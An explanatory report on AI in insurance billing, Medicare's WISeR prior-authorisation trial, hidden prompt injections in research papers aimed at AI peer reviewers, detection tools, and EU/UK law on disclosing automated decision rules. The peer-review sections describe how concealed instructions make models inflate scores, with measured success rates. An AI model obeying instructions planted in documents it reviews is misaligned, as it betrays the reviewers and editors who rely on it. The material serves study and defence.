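Suppose three clinics each see 100 patients, of whom 50 need a complex visit worth $130 and 50 need a simple one worth $100. An accurate bill is $11,500. The first clinic has no AI, and its busy doctors document only 40 of the complex visits. The second clinic's AI scribe documents all 50. The third clinic's software makes 60 visits look complex. The insurer then cuts all fees by 5.1%, which returns the third clinic's bill to about $11,200, the same as when its doctors wrote their own notes and documented 40 complex visits.

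| Clinic | Complex visits billed | Payment before the cut | Payment after the cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 40 | $11,200 | $10,631 |
| Accurate AI | 50 | $11,500 | $10,915 |
| Aggressive AI | 60 | $11,800 | $11,200 |

The clinic that exaggerates ends up with the old payment, while the accurate one earns less than it did before it bought the software. The clinic without AI loses the most, even though it billed only for work it did. Dai and colleagues expect small practices and clinics that serve poor patients to lose the most in this way, because they are slower to adopt these tools.

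Downcoding individual visits is fairer if someone reads the notes properly, but it also makes the wording of a note more valuable. In *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, many clinicians said they valued AI scribes partly for capturing the language that payment rules require. Some of this language honestly describes a real case. However, if the same phrases appear in every note, they no longer help the insurer find the patients who needed more care.

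### Medicare's experiment with paying for refusals

Insurers can also refuse to cover a treatment in advance through prior authorisation, which requires a doctor to get approval before providing it. Traditional Medicare used prior authorisation for only a few services until January 2026, when it began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), a six-year trial in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial covers services that officials consider prone to fraud or misuse, such as spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds. There was good reason to examine some of these services, since Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026).

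Doctors upload the patient's records to a private company, which differs by state. AI can approve a request immediately, but a clinician must review every refusal. The head of Humata Health, the company for Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that 88% of requests with enough clinical support get an "immediate yes". By his figure, the other 12% have to wait. A doctor can also treat the patient without requesting approval first, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

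The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, pays the companies a share of the money their refusals save. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out several safeguards. A company gets no payment if the doctor later wins on resubmission or appeal. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, at the company's expense. CMS also audits decisions and reduces payments for inaccuracy or delay.

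As a hypothetical example, suppose a company earns $100 by wrongly refusing an injection and spends $20 handling each resubmission. If 70% of doctors resubmit and win, the company still earns an average of $16 per wrongful refusal, because it keeps the $100 in the other 30% of cases. Wrongful refusals become unprofitable only when more than 83% of doctors resubmit and win. The safeguard therefore depends on doctors having the time to contest refusals.

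The quality score adds less protection than it seems to. A poor score reduces a company's payments by only 5% to 10%, according to a guide in the trial records published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for them. CMS can also withhold payments altogether or remove a company from the trial. These penalties should deter companies more, provided that CMS is willing to use them.

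The first results varied widely between states. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed at first. In Washington, the company Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, so even an honest clinic was more likely than not to be refused. Ohio's company, Innovaccer, warned CMS a month before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until it was. A dishonest clinic there could have got anything approved during that time.

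Delays harmed even patients who were eventually approved. Senator Cantwell's office describes a retired mailman named Edgerly, whose back pain kept him from leaving the house or driving. WISeR's reviewers refused his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first application. He tried to pay for it himself in the meantime, but his provider would not let him. Officials had promised decisions within 72 hours, but EFF found one request that had waited 83 days.

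Some of the refusals also look like misreadings. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, yet reviewers refused the procedure because of numbness. Doctors suspect AI errors. The companies say that people make the final decisions, and the head of Humata says he has not heard of any AI hallucinations. But a clinician who relies on a faulty AI summary could easily repeat its mistake.

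CMS noticed many of the problems itself. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. New Jersey's company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Arizona's had sent no decision letters, and CMS had received complaints that Virtix's were blank or incomplete. As in Michigan, people can't answer an objection that nobody has explained. The companies that replied mostly blamed the rushed start, and CMS's letters don't show how many patients missed care they needed.

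The trial also lets Washington's providers earn a year's exemption from review if reviewers approve enough of their requests. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) gives the threshold as 90% of at least 10 requests, while Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026) gives it as 80%. An exemption spares honest doctors a lot of paperwork, but a doctor could submit only the clearest cases until he qualifies and then bill for doubtful ones. CMS should therefore still check a few of the exempt doctors' claims at random.

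Congress has come close to stopping the trial. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. A House committee approved a ban on funding the trial, but it never became law. As of early December, the trial was still running.

### Appeals, lawsuits and the clinician's signature

Few people appeal a refusal, and the chance of winning depends heavily on the programme. The table combines figures from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report on 19 insurers by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). In KFF's Medicare Advantage figures, successful appeals include partial reversals.

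| Requests | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Traditional Medicare, selected services, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |

Both people and software made these decisions, so the reversal rates don't measure AI's errors. They also don't measure how often refusals in general are wrong, because people appeal the cases they expect to win and may add a document that was missing the first time. The insurers' reversal rates were much lower for some other kinds of care, including 43% for rehabilitation hospitals, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*.

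Even so, the many refusals that nobody appeals are a serious concern. Medicare Advantage insurers refused about 4.1 million requests in 2024 and reversed some 380,000 of those refusals on appeal. About 3.6 million were never appealed. If even a fifth of those appeals would have succeeded, nearly twice as many bad decisions went uncorrected as were corrected on appeal.

AI could help by making appeals easier. Several companies now offer tools that draft an appeal letter from a refusal notice and the patient's records. In Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals that patients and doctors appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, but it barely changed between 2023 and 2024, so these figures show little sign of a surge caused by AI. A tool that finds the relevant scan and the insurer's coverage rule could help an honest patient a great deal. It could also invent a symptom or misquote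 a study, and an insurer that catches one such mistake may distrust the rest of the letter. If insurers use AI to answer large numbers of AI-written appeals, patients may wait just as long for a person to look at their case.

Families also sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it had used an algorithm from naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, in place of doctors' judgement to cut off skilled nursing care, and that 90% of the algorithm's refusals were wrong. They based the 90% on successful appeals, so it has the same weakness as the figures in the table. UnitedHealth denied that the algorithm made coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue. The inspector general found that naviHealth refused 14% of requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11%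 when insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal.

Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make refusals based on medical necessity. Washington, Texas and Arizona also do not allow AI alone to refuse care on these grounds, according to Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. These state laws generally do not apply to Medicare, a federal programme, though WISeR has a similar rule.

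A clinician's signature on a refusal offers little protection if the clinician never reads the file. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Such reviews might satisfy a law that only requires a clinician to make the refusal. Regulators could instead check how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the software. A reviewer who almost never overrules it may have excellent software or may have stopped reading the files, and an independent check of some cases would show which.

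### False scans and false notes

Doctors often support a request with a medical image, and tiny changes to an image can make AI misread it even when it still looks normal to a person. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson et al., 2019) demonstrated this with classifiers for eye disease, collapsed lung and skin cancer, and argued that billing gives people a motive to make such changes. If an insurer pays for an operation only when its software finds a disease in the scan, a dishonest provider has a reason to alter the scan so that the software finds one.

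The demonstration did not uncover an actual fraud, and it tested classifiers that each performed a single task. A payer in 2026 can have a multimodal model compare a scan with the radiologist's report, the patient's earlier scans and the doctor's notes. This comparison makes deception harder, but it doesn't show that current models are safe. A payer should have independent experts test its system before relying on it to approve treatment.

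Most overbilling doesn't require a provider to alter a scan. Adding a sentence about a symptom takes almost no effort, leaves no altered pixels to detect and is harder to disprove. A false scan can also do more harm than a false photograph of a car, because another doctor may later find it in the patient's file and treat her for a disease she doesn't have. Finlayson and colleagues suggested storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the machine captures it, much like a provenance record. Hospitals could do this more easily than people who photograph their own cars, because hospitals own the machines and keep the files.

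False notes can also arise without dishonesty. An AI scribe might record a routine examination that the doctor skipped, and the doctor might sign the note without noticing. The insurer then pays for work that nobody did. Because the doctor gains from the mistake, he has little reason to read more carefully. Dai and colleagues recommend that health systems disable automatic acceptance and make doctors actively review the diagnoses and billing details.

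### Whether AI on both sides helps patients

Using AI both to write claims and to review them could improve decisions. The next doctor can learn of a neglected illness from a complete note, and patients avoid a wait when software approves clear cases at once. Prior authorisation can also save a lot of money without using AI or paying anyone for refusals. According to KFF, an earlier Medicare programme for non-emergency ambulance rides saved about $650 million over four years.

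However, much of the effort so far has gone into moving money between doctors and payers. A clinic pays for a scribe, the insurer pays for software to downgrade the clinic's bills, and the clinic may then hire staff to dispute the reductions. Some Washington hospitals have hired staff to handle WISeR's paperwork, and Medicare expects to pay its contractors for more appeals. Patients also lose time. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, spent 10 hours on the road over two trips to get one injection, according to KFF Health News.

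Medicare could learn whether the reviews are worth this cost by having independent clinicians do blind checks of randomly chosen approvals and refusals, much as Michigan could test its food assistance software. In a June 2026 letter, Representative DelBene's office (2026) asked CMS for more basic figures, including waiting times, appeal rates and the number of refusals in each state. CMS could also pay companies the same fee for a correct approval as for a correct refusal, so they would no longer earn more by refusing.

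## Hidden instructions aimed at AI reviewers of research papers

Some researchers have put hidden instructions in their papers telling AI to praise the work. A hidden instruction is text written for an AI reader and concealed from human readers. Unlike a doctor's exaggerated note, which still describes a patient, it addresses the AI directly. The best-documented cases come from peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it.

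### Why a model may obey the document it is judging

When a reviewer uploads a paper and asks a language model to assess it, the model receives the request and the paper as one stream of text. Developers train models to give priority to the user's request, but training does not guarantee that they will, so a model may follow a sentence in the paper that reads like an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction comes from a document rather than from the user.

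An insurer can detect a forged invoice by comparing it with other records, but this check can miss a hidden instruction, which contains no factual statement and can appear in a file where every fact is true. Adding the instruction takes the same effort however weak the case is, as does forging a letter that can support any score, so a stricter cut-off does not deter people from using one.

Peer review differs from insurance and benefits decisions in several ways. Many journals forbid reviewers to use AI, so a hidden instruction often works only if a reviewer breaks the rules, whereas an insurer chooses to use its software. A paper usually has several reviewers and an editor. A rejected author can try another journal, while someone who loses a benefit may have no other income. A weather record can settle whether there was a storm, but no outside record can settle whether a paper is good. Many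 papers are public, however, so outsiders can search them for hidden text, which they can't do with private claim files.

### What turned up in preprints

In July 2025, the news magazine Nikkei Asia reported hidden instructions in 17 preprints, papers that authors post online before or during peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions, including Waseda, KAIST, Peking and Columbia universities, according to an extract in Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*. Most of the papers were in computer science.

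The psychologist Zhicheng Lin then ran his own searches, which he describes in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2026). He found 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv and none on four other servers. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained detailed instructions for the review's content. Many of the instructions were identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

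The true number was probably higher, because authors could hide an instruction during review and remove it before making the paper public. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a later case that fits this pattern. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found an instruction in a preprint that was missing from the journal version.

Some authors admitted that the practice was inappropriate, and one planned to withdraw a paper. Others defended it as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI. Their complaint about such reviewers may be justified. *LLM usage and manipulation in peer review* (2025), an article on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes one author's account of a paper rejected after a review that appeared to be written entirely by AI. The editors did not assign another reviewer.

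Lin rejects the defence that the instructions were traps to catch reviewers using AI. A real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, and all the instructions he found favoured the author. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, did find a genuine trap, a paper with an instruction for any AI reviewer to include a particular phrase and otherwise leave the review unchanged. An editor can therefore test the excuse by checking whether the instruction favours the author.

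### How conferences and publishers responded

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also used hidden instructions, to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper, asking any AI reader to include two phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance.

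The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had promised not to use AI. Of these, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and the conference rejected 497 papers linked to them. Staff checked every case by hand, and the organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 0.01%. This was a far higher standard of proof than Michigan's unemployment agency applied, but the rejections also penalised co-authors who may have known nothing about the review.

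The trap probably missed most of the forbidden AI use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey in which 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI. The organisers acknowledged that the trap might catch only careless reviewers who copied the AI's answer. It also relied on hiding text from reviewers, and some scientists decried a conference's use of such traps, according to an item in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* of 4 July 2026.

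ICML also randomly assigned some reviewers to the ban and others to a policy that allowed limited AI help. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. But many reviewers in both groups broke the rules, so the result doesn't show that AI has no influence on reviews.

Rules against hidden instructions have become stricter. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) classified them as research misconduct for 2026, and guidelines in South Korea now ban them, as Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted in September. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* lets the conference keep the names of people who break its rules and share those names with other conferences and journals on request.

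In November 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a biomedical engineering paper that contained hidden instructions. It said the paper had breached its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the authors confirmed inserting the text. The instructions had remained in the paper through review, editing and publication.

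Rules on reviewers' use of AI remain inconsistent. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gives every paper submitted to its conference a review openly written by AI, alongside the human ones. The AI review contains no score, so a hidden instruction has less to inflate.

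### How well the instructions work

Older models were easy to manipulate. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on versions of a single urology paper. A hidden instruction raised the share of reviews recommending acceptance from 0% to nearly 100%. It also made the models worse at finding flaws the researchers had planted, so a person reading the review would have had fewer reasons to doubt its verdict.

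*Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 or earlier on 180 medical papers. The researchers first asked each model for a recommendation, then inserted a hidden instruction in the paper to recommend the opposite. The models changed their answer in 84.4% of cases, ranging from 57.2% for Claude Opus 4 to 100% for DeepSeek-V3. When warned to disregard any such instruction, they still changed it in 76.8% of cases. DeepSeek-V3 reported the hidden text in 61% of the papers but changed its recommendation in nearly all of them.

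However, the models had accepted most of the papers at first, so most of these instructions were to reject the paper. Only 77 of the 720 tests were attempts to turn a rejection into an acceptance, which is what a strategic claimant would want. These succeeded 75% of the time without the warning and 40% with it. A warning may therefore help more than the overall figure suggests, though 77 tests is a small sample.

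In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested hidden instructions on GPT-5-mini with 1,441 papers. General requests for a favourable review had only minor effects, but instructions aimed at one part of the review, such as the score, could change it substantially.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on 898 papers from three past conferences. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the three conferences for papers that a model had first scored below 8 out of 10.

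| Model | Papers whose score rose | Papers raised to 8 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26–96% | 26–94% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36–78% | 25–68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73–74% | 63–69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7–13% | 0–5% |

Newer models were not always safer. Gemini 3 Flash came out more than a year after GPT-4o-mini and was still easy to manipulate. For the more resistant models, some of the increases may be ordinary variation between runs. The newest models in the study date from spring 2026, so later ones may do better.

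A model that resists a blatant demand for praise may still follow other instructions in a document. Shortly before its 2026 deadline, ICML found that most leading models complied more than 80% of the time when it asked them to include two phrases. A model may have less reason to refuse a request that looks harmless. An insurer that tests its system only with crude demands for payment could therefore overestimate the system's safety.

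### When imperfect detection helps

The economist Joshua Gans argues that whether a journal should catch as many hidden instructions as it can depends on how good the AI is. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* (Gans, 2025) models a game in which authors choose whether to hide an instruction, referees choose whether to rely on AI, and hidden instructions have a set probability of being detected.

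In an invented example, 50 of 100 papers are good. The journal screens all 100 and rejects any in which it detects a hidden instruction. The referee of each remaining paper either reads it, which gives the right verdict 90% of the time, or submits the AI's verdict. The AI gives the right verdict on 60% of papers without an instruction, but always recommends accepting a paper with one. The referee gains 10 points for a right verdict, loses 4.2 by reading the paper and loses none by using AI.

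Suppose first that every referee uses AI. An honest author has a 60% chance of acceptance with a good paper and a 40% chance with a bad one. An author who hides an instruction succeeds whenever the journal misses it. The authors' choices then depend on the chance of detection:

- Below 40%, authors of both good and bad papers gain by cheating.
- Between 40% and 60%, only authors of bad papers gain.
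- Above 60%, nobody gains.

If the journal detects 97% of hidden instructions, nobody uses them. Reading a paper would raise a referee's accuracy from 60% to 90%, but this is worth only 3, too little to justify the effort of reading. Every referee therefore uses AI, and the journal accepts 30 good papers and 20 bad ones.

Now suppose the journal detects only 50% of hidden instructions. If every referee still used AI, every author with a bad paper would cheat. The AI would then be right about only 40% of the papers that reached referees, so reading the papers themselves would be worth 5 and referees would start doing so. But if all referees read the papers, hidden instructions would be useless and authors would stop using them. The two sides settle in between, with a third of referees using AI and two-thirds of authors with bad papers cheating. The journal then accepts 40 good papers and 10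 bad ones.

If the AI is right 95% of the time, referees instead keep using it even when bad papers contain hidden instructions, because reading the papers would still not be worth the effort. If the journal detects 50% of the hidden instructions, it accepts the 25 bad papers whose instructions it misses. The table shows what share of the accepted papers are good.

| Chance of detection | AI that is right 60% of the time | AI that is right 95% of the time |
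| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 66% |
| 97% | 60% | 95% |

Gans warns that publishing can collapse when referees leave all their reviewing to a poor AI. If readers gave up on a journal when fewer than 70% of its papers were good, the journal in the middle column would survive only with intermediate detection. In his model, intermediate detection loses this advantage once AI reviews reach intermediate or high quality, and strong detection becomes best.

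There is some evidence that AI reviewers have been poor at rejecting weak papers. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini gave acceptable scores to 479 of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected. This was partly because it scored papers generously overall, which a journal could correct by raising the score required for acceptance.

I doubt that a journal should deliberately let some cheating succeed, even if its AI is poor. Partial detection helps only by making the AI unreliable enough that referees go back to reading the papers, and a journal could instead check the referees' work directly. The case for partial detection is even weaker for insurance claims. A fully automated insurer has no referee who might start reading, so each hidden instruction it misses only leads to a bad payment.

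Journals can also test how AI affects their reviewers. In a later paper, *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, Gans suggests giving an AI report to randomly chosen reviewers and comparing how much reviewers disagree under different policies. A journal can do this without knowing which papers are good.

### Defences for systems that read documents

One defence is Murray's tool, PhantomLint, which first looks for passages that resemble instructions to an AI. It then takes a picture of that part of the page, uses text recognition to read the picture, and compares the result with the text stored in the file. Words that are in the file but not in the picture are probably hidden. The tool found the instructions in all 26 documents that Murray made to test different ways of hiding them.

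The tool's false alarm rate was about 0.09% on a collection of 3,402 documents, including papers, CVs and theses. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 9 of 10,000 honest documents. If 10 others contained hidden instructions and it found them all, about half its alarms would be right, well above the 27% in the earlier example of fraud flags. But claims contain many scanned letters and photographed receipts, so an insurer would need to measure the rate on its own files. The tool could also miss an instruction that doesn't resemble the examples on its list.

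Another defence is to clean the submission before the model reads it. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes converting each grant application into a standard form that keeps only its structure and the text a person can see. The system would record anything suspicious instead of silently deleting it. However, a faulty converter could remove a table or footnote that supports an honest application.

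Bicakci therefore adds a signed record of each evaluation, containing digital fingerprints of the original file and the cleaned version, the identity of the model and scoring rules, and the result. The evaluation runs in a protected part of the computer that can prove which software ran. An appeal body could then check that the agency had used the approved model on the right document, without revealing the scoring rules to applicants. The record cannot show that the decision was fair or correct.

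Such a record would help a claimant most after an accusation. Text hidden from people and addressed to an AI is better evidence of intent than the wage discrepancies that Michigan treated as fraud, but it doesn't show who hid it. A garage could hide an instruction in an invoice that its customer passes on in good faith. An insurer should therefore ask the claimant where the document came from before alleging fraud.

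None of these defences stops an author from tailoring the visible text to an AI reviewer. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) reports that revisions that changed only how papers presented their findings raised AI reviewers' scores by 1.21 points on average. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) found that optimising a paper's abstract for an AI reviewer took about five minutes and cost $1. Some of this tailoring is good editing, and no filter can reliably separate out the rest. Reviewers would have to judge the findings separately from the prose, much as an insurer can ask for facts separately from a claim letter.

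### Attempts in hiring, courts, grants and claims

Hidden instructions have spread beyond research papers. Murray found numerous CVs that contained them, almost all telling the AI to recommend the candidate. The CVs show that applicants expected software to read them, but they don't show that the instructions got anyone a job. Bicakci treats hidden instructions in grant applications as a risk and reports no cases.

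The documented case closest to a benefit or insurance claim comes from a court. In August 2026, Techdirt's *prompt injection* page covered a plaintiff without a lawyer who was caught hiding instructions in court filings and responded by hiding more. About a year earlier, Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned that hidden text could bias an AI summary without the judge seeing the text.

None of these sources documents a hidden instruction in an insurance or benefit claim. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because outsiders found the preprints by searching public files and cannot search claims. An insurer or benefit agency could check by running a tool like Murray's on the documents it holds.

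## Whether the decision rule must be disclosed: Spain, the EU and the UK

Outsiders could find hidden instructions in research papers because the papers were public, but governments rarely publish the software that decides benefit claims. Some argue that publishing it would help people cheat. Colombia's planning department made this argument when it kept its poverty formula secret. In Europe, judges have started to decide how much a government must disclose about such software, and to whom.

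### Bosco and the electricity discount

Spain gives poorer households a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. The Spanish Supreme Court's judgment *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) describes how households apply for it. A household applies to its electricity company, which enters the details in Bosco, a government computer program launched in November 2017. Bosco checks them against official records, including tax and social security data, to determine whether the applicant meets the requirements. The company receives the result and has to follow it.

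This design protects applicants' privacy because the company never sees their income. But when Bosco finds that an applicant does not qualify, it gives no reason, and the applicant has no other way to get one.

The requirements themselves are public. Most applicants qualify if their income is below a limit, which is higher for some households, such as those with a disabled member. Large families and pensioners on the minimum pension qualify whatever their income.

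Civio, a Madrid non-profit that monitors public bodies, began hearing from people who thought Bosco had wrongly refused them. *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), an article by the free software group FSFE, mentions a widowed pensioner whom Bosco rejected even though her status entitled her to the discount at any income. Civio also told the court that Bosco asked large families for a form of consent that the law didn't require.

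According to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), 1.1 million of the 5.5 million people eligible for the discount received it. An earlier government had expected 2.5 million to benefit. Civio blamed the software, but also the complicated application process and the lack of reasons for refusals, so the gap does not measure Bosco's error rate.

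### Seven years to get a court order

In September 2018, Civio asked the ministry for Bosco's technical specification, test results and source code. The ministry didn't reply. In February 2019, Spain's transparency council ordered it to release everything except the code, which the council considered protected by copyright.

Civio received a description of what the program was meant to do and a set of test cases showing how it should treat different applicants. These documents can reveal a mistake in the design, but not whether the code follows the design.

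A judge rejected Civio's appeal in December 2021. He reasoned that a public body made the decision, using Bosco as a tool, and that anyone refused could challenge the decision and show that they met the legal requirements. He also accepted expert evidence that attackers could search the code for undiscovered flaws and use them to reach sensitive data, such as whether an applicant had a disability or suffered domestic violence. The National Court agreed in 2024. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) notes that the government report behind this ruling warned that attackers could mine cryptocurrency on official computers.

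The Tribunal Supremo overturned these decisions in September 2025 and ordered the government to give Civio the code. It accepted that the state held the copyright but gave this little weight, because copyright exists to reward creators and help them recover their costs, and the government had written Bosco to perform a public duty, not to compete in a market. The government could also limit any harm by requiring Civio to keep the code confidential or forbidding it to use the code for other purposes.

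The judges accepted that publishing code can make a program's security flaws more dangerous. But the government's expert had said this of every program, so refusing disclosure on that ground would mean refusing every request for source code. The lower courts had not weighed the risk against the public interest. The code contained no applicants' data, and outside scrutiny could help the government find and repair weaknesses. The judges pointed out that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

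A description of Bosco's functions was not enough because the public interest in disclosure was strong. Bosco decided on a social right automatically and without giving reasons. A mistake in the code affects every applicant in the same situation, not just the files one clerk handles. There was also no independent authority to check that such programs worked properly.

Civio (2025) is right that the ruling now applies to any algorithm that public bodies use and that affects citizens, in the sense that the interests must be weighed in each case. But the judges said only that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, so a government with a specific, well-documented risk could still win the right to withhold it.

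The ruling also leaves the question of gaming largely open. The government's security argument was about hackers, not dishonest applicants. The National Court had mentioned the need to protect inspection and control, which might have covered gaming, but the Tribunal Supremo dismissed this point because nobody had explained how it applied.

The risk of applicants gaming the system would have been a weak reason to withhold Bosco's code. Applicants can already read the legal requirements, and knowing the code doesn't let them change their tax records. The main danger is a bug that approves people who don't qualify, which a dishonest applicant could find in the code and exploit until the ministry fixed it.

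It is unclear whether Civio has the code yet. *Towards transparency of automated decisions* offers the court papers, the functional description and the test cases for download, but not the code, and Civio's English news list had not announced the code's delivery by the end of August 2026. Civio may have received the code on condition of confidentiality, which the judgment allows.

The judgment is binding only in Spain. FSFE points out that a 2016 French law treats source code as a government document, though French courts have sometimes refused access. It also points out that a Dutch court refused to release the code of an app for watching parliamentary debates.

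### What EU law gives a refused claimant

Civio relied on a freedom of information law that anyone can use. People whose claims are refused by software have further rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and protects the person's interests. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can have a human step in, give their side and contest the result. The rules are stricter for health data.

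Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Spain's data protection authority decided in November 2024 that Bosco makes automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22, even though an electricity company passes on the result.

The Court of Justice of the EU addressed a similar division of labour in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023). A German lender refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective right to an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision.

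The same reasoning could apply to an insurer that buys fraud scores from another company. If the insurer's staff refuse nearly every claim with a high score, the seller may be making automated decisions, even if its contract says otherwise. If the staff treat the score as one reason among several to look more closely, Article 22 probably doesn't apply.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) concerned how much a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal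 data had been different.

If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't settle the matter in advance by always favouring the company.

The court's suggested explanation could also help people cheat. The imaginary Colombian family that narrowly missed out on health insurance would learn that one appliance made the difference. The family could correct the record if the interviewer had counted a broken fridge, but if the record was right, it would know how much to hide next time. Countries could address this to some extent under Article 23 of the EU's GDPR, which allows them to pass laws restricting these rights when necessary and proportionate, for example to prevent crime or protect social security.

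### Which systems the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. In insurance, the high-risk category covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. It doesn't include software that settles motor or home claims, and the entry for health insurance doesn't mention claims.

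Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. They must also protect the systems against manipulation, which matters for software that reads claimants' documents. Public authorities must assess the effects on people's rights before using such a system. A person affected by a resulting decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right applies even if an official made the final decision.

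These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. A claimant refused today must therefore rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

The Act also doesn't cover software that only applies rules written entirely by people. That probably excludes Bosco, and would have excluded Michigan's MiDAS, though both show how much harm fixed rules can do. A system that only prepares a case for an official can sometimes fall outside the high-risk category, but not if it profiles people, as a model that scores claimants for fraud usually does.

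### How Britain keeps its selection model secret

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) discloses much less about how it selects claims for checking. It already uses a model to pick out requests for Universal Credit advances. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is now testing AI to choose existing claims for review, amid concerns about bias, transparency and stress for claimants. The DWP says staff will make all the decisions.

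British rules on automated decisions give claimants little help because staff make the decisions, and the rules mainly protect people when no human is meaningfully involved. The *SCHUFA* ruling doesn't bind British courts. Freedom of information law allows an agency to withhold details that could hinder the prevention or detection of crime, if the public interest favours secrecy.

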